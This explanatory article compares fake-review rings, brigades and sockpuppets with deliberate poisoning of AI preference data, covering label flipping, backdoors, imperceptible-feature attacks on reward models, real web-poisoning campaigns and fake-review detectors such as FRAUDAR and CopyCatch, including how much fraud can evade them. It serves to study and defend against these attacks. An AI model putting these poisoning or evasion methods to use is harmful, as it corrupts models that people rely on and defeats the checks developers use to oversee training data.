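# Fake reviews, review bombing and Wikipedia sockpuppets as precedents for poisoning AI preference data

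## What are fake-review rings, brigades and sockpuppets, and why compare them with AI annotators?

Many websites rely on the judgments of strangers. Online shops rank products by star ratings, film sites publish audience scores, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors settle disputes about articles through public discussion. For about two decades, organised groups have corrupted these judgments, sometimes for money and sometimes for a cause. AI companies now collect similar judgments to train their models, asking large numbers of people which of two AI answers is better. An adversary who controlled enough of these judgments could change how the models behave.

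A ring is a group of accounts or people that coordinate their judgments while appearing independent. Most review rings work for pay. For example, a seller of phone chargers might recruit buyers in a private chat group and refund the price to everyone who posts a five-star review. Vote brigading means calling on an outside group to vote together on a poll, post or score. The voters are real people and usually unpaid. In February 2020, a YouTuber urged his subscribers to give the anime series *Interspecies Reviewers* ten out of ten on the fan site MyAnimeList, and a day later it was the second highest rated series there. In review bombing, many people post ratings in a short period to punish or promote a target, often for reasons unrelated to its quality. A brigade can start a review bombing, but one can also happen without an organiser. A sockpuppet is an account run by someone who conceals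 that they also control other accounts. In 2015, volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts that they had tied to one covert paid-editing operation.

Forty paid buyers, forty loyal fans and forty sockpuppets can look exactly alike on a product page. They differ in who controls the accounts and what they want, which is also hard to see among the people who label data for AI.

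### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference annotation is work in which a person compares two or more AI answers and records which is better. It comes late in the making of a model. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then on a smaller set of example answers. After that, annotators go to work. Each task presents a prompt and two answers; the annotator reads both, picks one and moves on to the next task. An invented record might look like this (the company in it does not exist):

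| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What is the cheapest way to send £200 to a relative in Kenya? |
| Answer A | Fees and exchange rates change often. Compare two or three services, and look at the amount that arrives rather than the advertised fee. |
| Answer B | Use PennyHeron. It is quick and cheap, and you can set it up in five minutes. |
| Recorded choice | A |

With many thousands of such records in hand, the developer can train a reward model, a separate model that learns from the annotations to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model gives every answer a numerical score, r, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person would choose A over B:

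P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the main model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the choices, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The best-known method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

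On both routes, only the recorded choice marks one answer as better. If the annotator enters B in the record above, the same training calculation pushes the model towards recommending PennyHeron instead of away from it.

Preference training also matters because it can repair earlier damage. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, first corrupted an image generator so that it drew Donald Trump when a user asked for a joker, and then gave it preference training with clean data. The planted behaviour gradually faded. An attacker who tampers with the preference data gets past that safeguard, but has less data to corrupt, since human feedback is expensive and preference datasets are far smaller than the text or image datasets used earlier.

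### Who does the comparing

Contractors recruited by intermediary companies do much of the work. The Turkish news site Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that Mercor has recruited 50,000 people. Joseph Cox of 404 Media obtained internal documents about contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. His article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), reports that a single project can include more than ten thousand of them.

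Crowdworkers take on smaller and worse-paid tasks through platforms such as Appen, OneForma and Telus. The journalist Tatiana Dias spent a year mapping these platforms and found that crowdworkers in Brazil earn less than two dollars an hour on average (Dias, 2026, *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*).

Ordinary users also give feedback when they press the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, though they are rating one answer rather than comparing two. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that developers collect these ratings and periodically update their models with them. This source of feedback is the most similar to a public review page, since anyone with an account can press the button. Other developers save money by downloading preference data that someone else has published, and they may know nothing about the people who made the choices.

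### The assumption that both systems share

A shop that averages star ratings and a developer that fits a reward model both treat many people's judgments as independent evidence. Independence matters because when a hundred people judge separately, their individual errors tend to cancel out, leaving a fair estimate of what people like them prefer.

Suppose a hundred people compare the two answers about sending money to Kenya, and seventy choose A. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that a person chooses A. Now one person with forty accounts chooses B forty times. A's share falls to 70 of 140, the best-fitting gap falls to zero, and the reward model no longer favors the careful answer over the advertisement, even though no honest annotator has changed their mind. In practice, many pairs receive only one label, and a reward model pools what it learns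 across similar prompts, so experiments are needed to find how many false choices an attacker needs.

Some people would gain from breaking the assumption, as some do with reviews. A money-transfer company would like chatbots to recommend it, a political campaign would like them to describe its candidate more favorably, and some opponents of AI would like the models to work badly.

### Poisoning, and the things that resemble it

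Annotator poisoning is when people who label training data deliberately give false judgments to change the model trained on them. The simplest method is to flip labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an annotator who can change the recorded choice but not the prompt or the answers, and calls this "arguably the most realistic scenario". Someone with more access, such as the publisher of a free dataset, can insert invented records. The attacker may want to damage the model generally, slant it towards one company, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

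An attacker can also poison preference data when every annotator is honest. Duan and colleagues designed pairs of pictures in which the more attractive one also carried features of a concept that the attacker wanted to promote. People cannot see those features, but the software that encodes the picture for the reward model detects them. Honest annotators prefer the attractive picture, and training on their choices leads the reward model to favor the attacker's concept. Attacks of this kind fall outside annotator poisoning as defined here, and the history of dishonest reviewers offers little guidance on them.

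Most bad labels have a more ordinary origin. If the record about Kenya came back with B as the choice, the annotator may like short, direct answers, which is honest disagreement. She may have clicked without reading because she was short of time. She may have pasted both answers into a chatbot and copied its verdict to finish sooner and collect her pay. Or PennyHeron may have paid her to choose B. The database would record the same letter in every case, so the label alone can't show why she chose it.

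Researchers therefore try to distinguish attacks from ordinary error. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) attributes random noise to annotation mistakes, limited expert involvement and other causes without an adversary. But honest error is not always random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often answer without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from how the question is asked. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. So a skew in the data is poor evidence of an attack, and a developer who discards unusual annotators to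 stop one may alter the model's values even when there is no attacker.

Contractors themselves say that cheating for pay is common. One told Cox that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught" using AI to do the work. These people want the wage and aren't trying to influence the model, but they can still cause harm because the developer is paying for human judgment and getting AI output instead.

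Coordination is separate from intent to change the model. Forbes reported that the Mercor manager in charge of work for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had enlisted his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. They acted together under a pretence, but their aim was money. A lone annotator who picks bad answers out of spite, by contrast, commits annotator poisoning without coordinating with anyone. The closest parallel to the review trade is a large group of annotators who appear independent but secretly act together to change the model.

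### What an older case can show

The record of rings and brigades can show that such operations are feasible and that strangers will take part under their own names for small rewards. Prices in the review trade give a rough idea of what it costs to buy a false judgment, although an annotator who has passed a hiring process may charge more than a shopper. Once a platform starts looking for them, operators commonly adapt by using camouflage, which is honest-looking activity that fraudulent accounts add to resemble ordinary users.

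Investigators often start by looking for lockstep behaviour, in which many accounts act on the same targets at about the same times. To find it, they may build a reviewer graph and search it for suspiciously dense clusters. The graph links reviewers to the products they reviewed, or products to each other through shared reviewers. Investigators also need ground truth, meaning cases known for certain to be fraudulent or honest, to train the detector and measure how often it errs. Which of these methods would work on AI annotators depends on what the developer records about them.

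However, even a large number of fake reviews cannot show that anyone has attacked AI preference data. They also cannot show how much damage an attack would do, because false votes affect a star average and a trained model differently. Both questions need evidence from AI systems.

### The public record as of October 2026

Searches of news coverage, security reporting and research papers up to mid-October 2026 found no publicly documented case of deliberate, organised poisoning of a developer's preference data. The attacks in the research literature are experiments in which the researchers supply the corrupted data themselves. Duan and colleagues describe an attacker's access to the annotation workforce as a premise of their work and "not a verifiable fact".

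The closest thing to a real case is an unnamed contractor Cox spoke to, who had worked on training models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. If this is true, some of those choices were annotator poisoning in the strict sense. But the account rests on a single anonymous source and mentions no accomplices. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Independent judgments do dilute a lone saboteur's choices, but a ring would take away that protection.

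There are also signs that impostors can get into the workforce. Several sources told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had worked for the company under stolen credentials. Such workers may only have wanted a salary, and the suspicion does not establish that anyone falsified a judgment, but it suggests that identity checks at a major supplier may not have kept false accounts out.

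Organised poisoning is already happening elsewhere in the AI supply chain, mostly through web pages. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners corrupted data, largely faulty computer code, to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning has gathered 46,000 followers since January, and that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) covers a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that, researchers say, someone built to sway chatbots' answers about candidates. The Israeli research institute INSS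 (2026) lists manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, alongside a Russian-linked network that places false material where AI systems may pick it up. These cases show that some people are motivated to poison AI systems, but they involve text and images that anyone can publish, whereas a ring of paid annotators would first have to get hired.

The more likely a case would be to surface, the more reassuring it is that none is known. Dias notes that the large technology companies usually do not disclose which data-work suppliers they use, and that workers often have to sign agreements not to discuss their tasks. Developers may not know either, since Forbes's sources said that Anthropic was unaware of the bonus scheme on its own account. But reporters did learn of the fraud at Mercor and the firings among OpenAI's contractors, and a large ring would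 need many people to keep quiet. A small group, or one person with several stolen identities, would be less likely to be exposed. Cox lists repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick completion as warning signs for contractors who check other contractors' work. An annotator who reads both answers carefully and then picks the worse one need not show any of these signs.

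## How does the market for fake reviews work, and does it pay?

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, documents the trade in fake Amazon reviews from the inside. Nobody has done the same for a ring of AI annotators. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred fake reviews from odd patterns in the ratings. For this study, research assistants joined the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers and noted which products the sellers were promoting. The researchers then followed those products on Amazon. The fullest account of the study is the first chapter of He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023).

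### How a seller buys five stars

Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Each day between late March and early October 2020, the researchers checked the top 30 group results, and on average about 23 of them dealt in fake reviews. These groups had about 16,000 members each, and sellers posted 568 requests per group per day. That makes roughly 13,000 requests a day, although the total counts many sellers and reviewers more than once because they belong to several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

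A seller posts a photograph of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after pp" (PayPal), then talks to an interested member by private message. The seller tells her what to type into Amazon's search box instead of sending a link, which is one of several precautions against detection. She buys the product with her own money. Sellers typically ask reviewers to wait ten days before posting, according to He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's August 2021 draft of *The Market for Fake Reviews*, though people anxious for their refund don't always wait. She then posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. The seller refunds the price through PayPal, and most sellers also cover the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For most products the reviewer got only the free product, but for about 15% the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15.

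Reviewers recruited through the Facebook groups buy the product on Amazon, so Amazon labels their reviews "Verified Purchase". Sellers accept only people in the United States who have an Amazon account and a history of past reviews, and they refund the purchase only if the review gives five stars. Many reviewers have not used the product or even opened the box. In an incentivised review, by contrast, the seller gives away a product in return for a review of any kind, and the reviewer normally discloses the gift.

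### Who buys them

From October 2019 to June 2020, the assistants scrolled through the groups and picked posts without regard to product type or how much attention a post had received. This gave them about 1,500 products. For each one, they recorded the earliest and latest request they could find to estimate when the campaign began and ended. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, but some long ones raised the average to 23 days.

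The researchers collected each product's new ratings and reviews daily, and twice a month they downloaded all its reviews to see which had disappeared. They recorded its sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by recent sales, twice a week. For comparison, they tracked 2,714 competing products, chosen because they appeared most often on the same search results pages.

Most of the products with purchased reviews were neither new nor badly rated. When the assistants first saw them in the groups, the products had an average rating of 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competitors, and a median of 45 reviews, against 59. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. But earlier campaigns that the assistants missed may have helped produce those good ratings.

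Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. The researchers found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China, mostly in the manufacturing region around Shenzhen and Guangzhou. In UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon's Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?*, Hollenbeck says that many of these manufacturers used to supply American brands and now sell directly to shoppers, which gives them less reason to protect a brand's reputation. Famous brands may also buy reviews through more private channels that the research assistants could not see.

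Two older studies of other industries also found more cheating among businesses without a big name. Mayzlin and colleagues (2014) studied hotels and argued, according to He's dissertation, that independent hotels whose owners have only one property gain more, on balance, from manipulating reviews, because a chain caught cheating would risk the reputation of every hotel that carries its name. They compared reviews on Expedia, where a reviewer had to have booked the hotel, with reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and found differences consistent with manipulation. This method would not work on the Facebook trade, where the fake reviewers buy the product.

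Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, using those the site's software filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had more close competitors, or had low ratings. The last finding does not match the Amazon sample, where the products were well rated. But Yelp's filter may make mistakes, and the Amazon products may have reached 4.4 stars by buying reviews before the study began, so it is hard to say whether the two markets differ.

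### What one review costs

The free product makes up most of the seller's cost, for example when it sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, and Amazon takes an 8% commission. This example uses the researchers' figures for sales tax (6.56%) and PayPal's fee (2.9%).

| Item | Seller's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Amazon passes on the price, less its 8% commission | +$23.00 |
| Seller refunds the price to the reviewer | −$25.00 |
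| Seller refunds the sales tax | −$1.64 |
| Seller pays the PayPal fee | −$0.73 |
| **Loss in cash** | **−$4.37** |
| Cost of making the product | −$15.00 |
| **Net cost of one review** | **−$19.37** |

The general formula is:

cost = M + P × (t + f + c) + b

Here M is the cost of making the product and P is its price. The letters t, f and c are the rates of sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission, and b is any cash bonus to the reviewer. Adding the average bonus of $6.24 would bring the cost in the example to about $25.60.

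An ordinary sale of the same product earns the seller $25 − $15 − $2 = $8. The fake review therefore pays for itself if it brings in 19.37 / 8 = 2.4 additional sales, or 3.2 with the bonus. If the seller pays no bonus, the price drops out of the calculation, and the break-even number depends only on the rates and on the margin, m, which is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product:

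break-even sales = (1 − m + t + f + c) / (m − c)

In the example m is 0.4. A better-made product that also sells for $25 might cost $20 to make. Each fake review would then cost its seller $24.37 and each ordinary sale would earn only $3, so the seller would need 8.1 additional sales per fake review to break even. At a given price, fake reviews are therefore a better deal for the seller whose product is cheaper to make and probably worse.

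The same calculation suggests why sellers in this market buy positive reviews of their own products rather than negative reviews of their rivals' products. A seller who paid for a one-star review of a rival's $25 product would spend about $27 refunding the reviewer, and the rival would keep the revenue from the sale. Any customers the rival lost would also be spread among many other sellers.

The formula leaves out the risk that Amazon punishes the seller and any later harm from angry customers. It also doesn't show how many sales a fake review brings in, so the researchers had to look at what happened on Amazon to find out.

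### What the seller gets

In the weeks after a campaign began, a product's new ratings rose from an average of 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. After adjusting for differences between products and between calendar weeks, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.11 stars in the first two weeks. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's January 2021 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, estimated 0.08. In both versions, ratings returned to their old level within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and stayed high for more than a month. Products also moved up in Amazon's search results and kept most of that improvement two months after the campaign ended.

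Sales rose as well, from an estimated average of about 16 units a week to about 20. Amazon doesn't publish unit sales, so for 683 products the assistants added units to a shopping basket until Amazon reported that the stock had run out, and repeated this every two days to see how fast the stock fell. The researchers based their estimates on these counts and the sales ranks.

The estimate of four additional sales a week fits poorly with the rest of the data. The January 2021 version reports about seven additional reviews a week, and each paid reviewer has to buy the product, so the reviewers' own purchases alone should exceed four. The appendix to He's dissertation describes a calculation of sales per day, so the weekly figure may be an error that understates the gain. Either way, the unit figures are not enough to determine whether the reviews were profitable.

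A simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of fake reviews, because sellers tended to start recruiting reviewers when their sales were falling, and many cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To separate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a change in Amazon's enforcement. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than normal and without its usual delay, so sellers who had begun recruiting at about that time got almost no reviews. These sellers had also sought fake reviews, and their prices and advertising changed in similar ways to those of other recruiting sellers, so their products show roughly what happens when a seller tries to buy reviews and fails.

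The researchers found 78 of these unlucky products. After matching them with similar products on age, ratings and number of reviews, they compared 48 with 987 whose sellers had recruited at other times. The best-selling product has a sales rank of 1, so a lower number is better. Among the unlucky products, the rank number rose by about 22% after recruiting began, as sales kept falling. Among the others it fell by about 16%. A product ranked 26,000th, which is close to the median in the sample, would have slipped to about 31,700th without the fake reviews and climbed to about 21,800th with them. The second number is 31% lower than the first, and that is the study's estimate of what the reviews caused. (The August 2021 draft gives 45.5% for the same result, which is how much higher the first number is than the second.)

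Paid reviewers presumably also bought the products whose reviews Amazon later deleted. If so, the comparison also removes sales to paid reviewers, which the unit figures include. The researchers repeated the test with false purge dates four weeks before and four weeks after the real one, and the difference disappeared, as expected if the purge had caused it.

The estimate rests on only 48 products, and the purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, when online shopping changed abruptly. The method accounts for changes that affected all products alike, but not for a sudden change in demand for those 48. The researchers also measured sales rank rather than profit, and never saw a seller's accounts. The evidence that fake reviews pay is a real gain in sales and a low break-even point, and the number of sellers who kept returning to the groups suggests that they also found fake reviews profitable.

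### Could fake reviews be harmless advertising?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews need not mislead anyone. In a theoretical paper from 2006, Dellarocas showed that mainly the better sellers buy them if demand rises more and more steeply with the rating. Suppose going from 3.5 to 3.7 stars brings a poor kettle two more sales a week, while going from 4.5 to 4.7 brings a good kettle ten. The maker of the good kettle will then pay for more fake reviews, the gap between the two ratings will widen, and shoppers who follow the stars will pick the better kettle more reliably than before. Such a demand pattern is plausible on Amazon, because ratings influence a product's place in the search results and a small gain near the top may win many more buyers.

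Economists have long made a similar argument about advertising. The maker of a good product can afford to spend more on winning the first sale, because good products earn repeat customers and recommendations. On this view, the seller of a good new product with no reviews might use a few fake ones to get started and then rely on the product's quality.

Ratings of the products in the study fell after the sellers stopped paying for reviews, which should not have happened if the argument were right. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short summary of the work by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the average of new ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and sales fell. Part of the rise in one-star reviews is arithmetic, since their share goes up when paid five-star reviews stop arriving. But ratings ended up significantly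 lower than they had been when the sellers started recruiting reviewers, and the end of a campaign can explain that only if the earlier ratings were inflated too.

Young products did worst. Among those listed on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaign. This counts against the idea that sellers of good new products use fake reviews to get buyers to consider them.

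The researchers also trained a text classifier to tell one-star reviews posted after a campaign from one-star reviews of the same products posted before it. Words typical of the later reviews included "broke", "return" and "waste money", while the earlier ones more often named details of particular products, such as "milk frother" and "duvet". The version of the classifier whose word lists they published was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the two groups overlap a great deal. The falling ratings are stronger evidence, though they are an imperfect measure of harm because people leave ratings for many reasons. A wave of one-star reviews does suggest that buyers got less than they had been led to expect.

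Dellarocas's result may still hold where its condition is met. But for most products in this sample, the fake reviews seem to have hidden poor quality, which fits the cost calculation.

### Profit before removal

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews, honest and fake, for products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook, compared with 23% for the competing products. The January 2021 version of the paper gave the first figure as about a third. *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales* (2022), from INFORMS, which published the final article, rounds it to "roughly half". Amazon seems to have chosen fairly well, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photographs than the ones it kept. But nobody outside the company knows which reviews were fake, so the share of fakes it caught is unknown.

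Deletion was also slow. Deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, a figure raised by some very long delays. Half were gone within 53 days, but the typical campaign lasted six days.

The delay matters even if Amazon finds and deletes every fake. The seller of the $25 product in the example needs 2.4 additional sales from each review to break even. If Amazon deleted each review after 53 days, one additional sale per review every 22 days would be enough, whereas deletion after a week would require all 2.4 sales in that week. The purge of March 2020 is the best evidence that speed makes a difference, because the affected products gained almost no reviews and their sales kept falling.

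Products kept their better positions in the search results even after Amazon had deleted many of their reviews, and the researchers did not see the company ban sellers or remove products as a punishment. They suggest that moving a product down the search results when its fake reviews are deleted could make the practice highly unprofitable. Amazon says it spent more than $500 million fighting fraud and abuse in 2019. It also earns a commission on every sale that a fake review brings in, and the researchers leave open whether it was weighing that income against its reputation or simply doing too little.

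So the share of fakes that a platform eventually removes is a poor measure of whether cheating pays. That depends more on how much the cheater gains before the removal, and whether the removal takes any of it back. Fake preference annotations take effect when an AI developer trains a model on them. The developer can hold annotations back and check them before training, whereas Amazon's customers were already reading the reviews while it decided which ones to delete. But if the developer discovers a ring of colluding annotators only after training, deleting their annotations won't change the finished model, which would need further training to undo their effect.

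## How are groups of fake reviewers detected?

Researchers first tried to detect fake reviews by examining them one at a time. According to *Think Outside the Dataset*, a paper on fraud across review sites, most earlier detectors applied machine learning to wording and writing style. Paid reviewers can evade these detectors. The Facebook recruits have good reason to sound like ordinary customers, and they can stop using any phrases a platform starts to filter out.

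Fake reviewers have a harder time hiding which products they review, and with whom. *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) describes three Amazon accounts that each gave five stars to the same three pieces of software, two of them versions of a program for recording internet music. The accounts posted all nine reviews within four days in December 2004, were among the first to review each product, and had reviewed nothing else when the researchers collected the data. None of the reviews copied another, and Amazon users had voted five of the nine entirely helpful. Anyone who read only one account's reviews would probably have believed them, but the pattern across all three strongly suggests that the accounts were working together.

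### The shortage of known fakes

Researchers had very little reliable data on which reviews were fake, because few paid reviewers admit to writing fakes and Mukherjee and colleagues considered it almost impossible to recognise one just by reading it.

One substitute was to commission fake reviews. Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso, in *Fake Opinion Detection*, describe how Ott and colleagues (2011) paid crowdworkers to write false reviews and combined them with truthful ones collected online. Many researchers later used this collection. But the false and truthful reviews came from different kinds of writers, so a classifier may learn to tell crowdworkers from holidaymakers and do well on the test without learning anything about lying. The crowdworkers also never had to get past a platform's filter, as professional fake reviewers do.

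Other researchers labeled reviews as fake if a platform had filtered them out. A detector trained this way learns to copy the filter, including its mistakes, and the fakes that matter most are the ones the filter misses. Amazon and Yelp have also released datasets for this research, but Fornaciari and colleagues point out that the companies said little about how they made the data.

### GSRank: reviewers who keep meeting

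Mukherjee and colleagues called their system GSRank, short for Group Spam Rank. They applied it to 109,518 Amazon reviews of 39,392 manufactured products, written by 53,469 reviewers.

GSRank first lists everyone who reviewed each product. It then uses frequent itemset mining, a standard technique for finding things that often occur together, to find every set of two or more reviewers who all reviewed at least three of the same products. The researchers set the minimum at three because reviewers who share only one or two products probably do so by chance. This step produced 7,052 candidate groups.

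Many candidates are innocent, since plenty of people review an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad because they like Apple. GSRank therefore scores each group on several kinds of suspicious behaviour, including how quickly its members posted:

time score = 1 − (days between the group's first and last review of a product) / τ

Here τ is a cut-off, and a group that takes longer than τ days scores zero. With an illustrative cut-off of 30 days, the three accounts above would score 1 − 4/30 = 0.87. Two other scores measure how far the group's average rating of a product differs from everyone else's and how similar the members' reviews are. For each behaviour, GSRank uses the group's score for its most suspicious product, so a group can't hide one blatant campaign among several mild ones.

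Finally, GSRank ranks the candidate groups from most to least suspicious, taking account of the relationships among groups, members and products. Candidate groups often share members, so evidence against one is also evidence about the others.

The researchers had to create their own standard to test the ranking. Eight employees of the online retailers Rediff Shopping and eBay.in spent about eight weeks separately judging 2,431 of the candidate groups as spam, not spam or borderline. They agreed unusually often, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. GSRank outperformed several standard machine-learning methods when tested against these judgments.

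The researchers had given the judges a list of warning signs, including reviews posted close together, which weakens this evidence. Some of the judges' agreement may come from that list, and GSRank also scores groups on how close together their reviews were posted. The test shows that software can reproduce the opinion of informed experts, but nobody knew which groups had really taken money.

GSRank also misses any group that has worked together on only one or two products. Mukherjee and colleagues thought few professional groups would target so few products, because a person who writes fake reviews for a living can't earn enough from one review. The method treats a set of accounts the same way whether several people control them or one person runs them all as sockpuppets.

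### CopyCatch: the same pages at the same times

Facebook faced a similar problem with Likes. A Page with many Likes appears popular and reaches more people, so some Page owners bought them. The sellers used fake accounts and real accounts that they had taken over with malware or stolen passwords. Facebook had no ground truth about whether any individual Like was honest, so Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), working at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, defined lockstep behaviour exactly in *CopyCatch* and searched for every group that met the definition.

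In their definition, a group is suspicious if at least n users have all liked the same m Pages and, on each Page, all their Likes fall within a time window of a fixed width. The window can fall at a different time for each Page. Suppose the limits are 20 users, five Pages and one week. Twenty accounts that all like a bakery in the same week of January and a band in the same week of March have matched on two Pages, and would be flagged if they matched on three more. A looser version requires each user to match on only a set share of the Pages, so a group can't avoid detection by having each account skip one.

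Searching every combination of users and Pages would take far too long. CopyCatch builds up one suspicious group at a time:

1. Start from a Like, which supplies a Page and a time, and find other users who liked that Page at about the same time. Add Pages that these users also have in common until there are m of them.
2. Keep the Pages fixed, and move each Page's time window to the position that captures the most users and Likes.
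3. Keep the windows fixed, and exchange a Page for another if the replacement covers all the same users and adds more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

In the basic version, neither adjustment can shrink the group, so the search must eventually stop. Facebook's version gives up that guarantee for speed and searches from many randomly chosen Likes in parallel. Beutel and colleagues tested its speed on up to 10.4 billion Likes, and Facebook was already using it when they published.

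They also calculated how many Likes a seller could still deliver. Suppose a seller controls 1,000 accounts and has 100 customers, each with one Page, and the limits are again 20 users, five Pages and one week. (Facebook kept its real limits secret.) All 1,000 accounts can safely like the first four Pages, because a group needs five Pages in common to meet the definition. From the fifth Page on, only 19 accounts can like each Page within a week. The seller can therefore deliver 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes at once, instead of 100,000.

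Waiting does not help the seller much. If the accounts liked the first four Pages in January, those matches still count in July, so the seller is still limited to fewer than 20 Likes a week on each new Page. A limit this strict on individual accounts would get in the way of ordinary users.

CopyCatch's exact limit applies only to sellers who fill one order after another with as many accounts as possible, though Beutel and colleagues say many sellers do this. A cleverer seller could spread the accounts so that few of them overlap. The most that seller could achieve depends on the Zarankiewicz problem, a graph theory question from 1951 that mathematicians haven't solved in general.

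SynchroTrap, a later system at Facebook, groups accounts by how similar their actions are over a sustained period.

### FRAUDAR: a score that camouflage cannot lower

A ring of fake reviewers leaves a dense block in the graph linking reviewers to products, where a small set of accounts has reviewed nearly all of a small set of products. Several older detectors look for dense blocks that have few links to the rest of the graph. Fraudsters can fool them with camouflage, for example by having each fake account also review popular products. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detector designed to catch fraudsters who know the whole graph and exactly how the detector works.

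FRAUDAR gives any block of accounts and products a score:

score = (sum of the weights of the links inside the block) / (number of accounts + number of products)

A link is one account's review of one product. Its weight is 1 / ln(d + 5), where d is the product's total number of reviews. Reviews of popular products get less weight because many honest people review them. Adding 5 keeps the weight from becoming infinite or erratic for products with very few reviews.

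Suppose 20 accounts each review the same 10 products, and nobody else reviews those products. The block has 200 links and 30 members. Each product has 20 reviews, so each link has a weight of 1 / ln(20 + 5) = 0.311, and the block's score is 200 × 0.311 / 30 = 2.07. A bestseller with 10,000 reviews from people who reviewed nothing else would form a block with a score of about 0.11.

Now suppose each of the 20 accounts also reviews 90 popular products. The score stays at 2.07 because the new reviews fall outside the block, and the 10 products still have 20 reviews each, so the weights inside the block don't change. If the weights instead depended on how active each account was, at 1 / ln(account's reviews + 5), the extra reviews would lower the block's score from 2.46 to 1.43. Fraudsters decide how many products their own accounts review, but they can't easily make honest customers review the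 products they promote.

Genuine reviews of those products lower the score. If 80 honest customers reviewed each of the 10 products, every link in the block would weigh less and the score would drop to 1.43. A ring is therefore easiest to detect when it supplies most of a product's reviews.

FRAUDAR searches for the highest-scoring block by starting with all accounts and products. It removes the account or product whose links add the least weight, updates the scores of its neighbours, and repeats this until nothing remains. It then reports the highest-scoring block it encountered. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links.

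This method doesn't always find the best block, but Hooi and colleagues proved that the one it reports has at least half the highest possible score:

- Call the best block's score s. Every member of that block must contribute at least s in link weight, because otherwise removing that member would raise the average.
- Consider the moment when FRAUDAR is about to remove the first member of the best block. The whole block is still present, so this member has links worth at least s.
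- FRAUDAR always removes the member with the least weight, so everyone else who remains also has at least s.
- Adding up these weights counts each link twice, once from each end. The remaining set therefore has a score of at least s/2, and FRAUDAR reports the best set that it passes through.

In the example, FRAUDAR must report a block with a score of at least 1.04. If the best block it finds scores less, the data cannot contain a ring like this one.

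Hooi and colleagues use the same reasoning to limit undetected fraud. If the reported block has score g, a ring of m accounts and n products can have at most this many links without being detected:

2 × (m + n) × g × ln(m/λ + 5)

Here λ is the smallest share of any promoted product's reviews that come from the ring. Using a set of TripAdvisor reviews and a λ of one half, the researchers calculated that a ring of 50 accounts promoting 100 to 1,000 products would have to make fewer than 2% of the possible links. With 500 products, that is an average of fewer than ten reviews per account.

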